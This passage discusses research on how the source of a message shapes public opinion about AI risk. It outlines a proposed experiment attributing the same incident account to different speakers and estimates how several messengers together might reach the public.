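Researchers have begun to run randomized experiments on how the messenger affects responses to messages about AI. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes a preregistered experiment in a representative American survey that varied both the content and the source of messages about racial bias in decisions, automation of jobs, and the social effects of language models. In a separate experiment on AI's energy use, attributing the information to a scientist or a news article made almost no difference. Neither experiment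 concerned loss of control or extinction. Listeners have less experience with these risks and might depend more on the speaker.

A direct test would give everyone the same account of a real incident and randomly vary whether it was attributed to a company's chief executive, a dismissed employee, METR, the pope, a senator or no one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups, the test would need about 400 people per group, or 2,400 in all. Testing whether a messenger worked among both Republicans and Democrats would require about 4,800 people.

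Such an experiment might still miss the value of having several messengers. Suppose each of five speakers is believed by 30% of the public. If the same people believe all five, the other four speakers add no one. If belief in one speaker is unrelated to belief in the others, 83% of the public will believe at least one. A campaign might therefore gain more from adding a speaker believed by only 20% of the public, if those people believe none of the current speakers, than from adding one believed by 40% who already believe another speaker.

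The 83% applies only if people hear all five speakers and the speakers say the same thing, which at present they do not. The pope talks about human dignity, Theusch about trucks and Yudkowsky about extinction, and someone convinced by one of them may not be convinced by the others. The speakers could agree on a narrower claim, such as that companies should not release systems they cannot control, and each explain it from what they know. They would also need to be open about working together, because people who found out that they had hidden this would have good reason to count the five as one voice.
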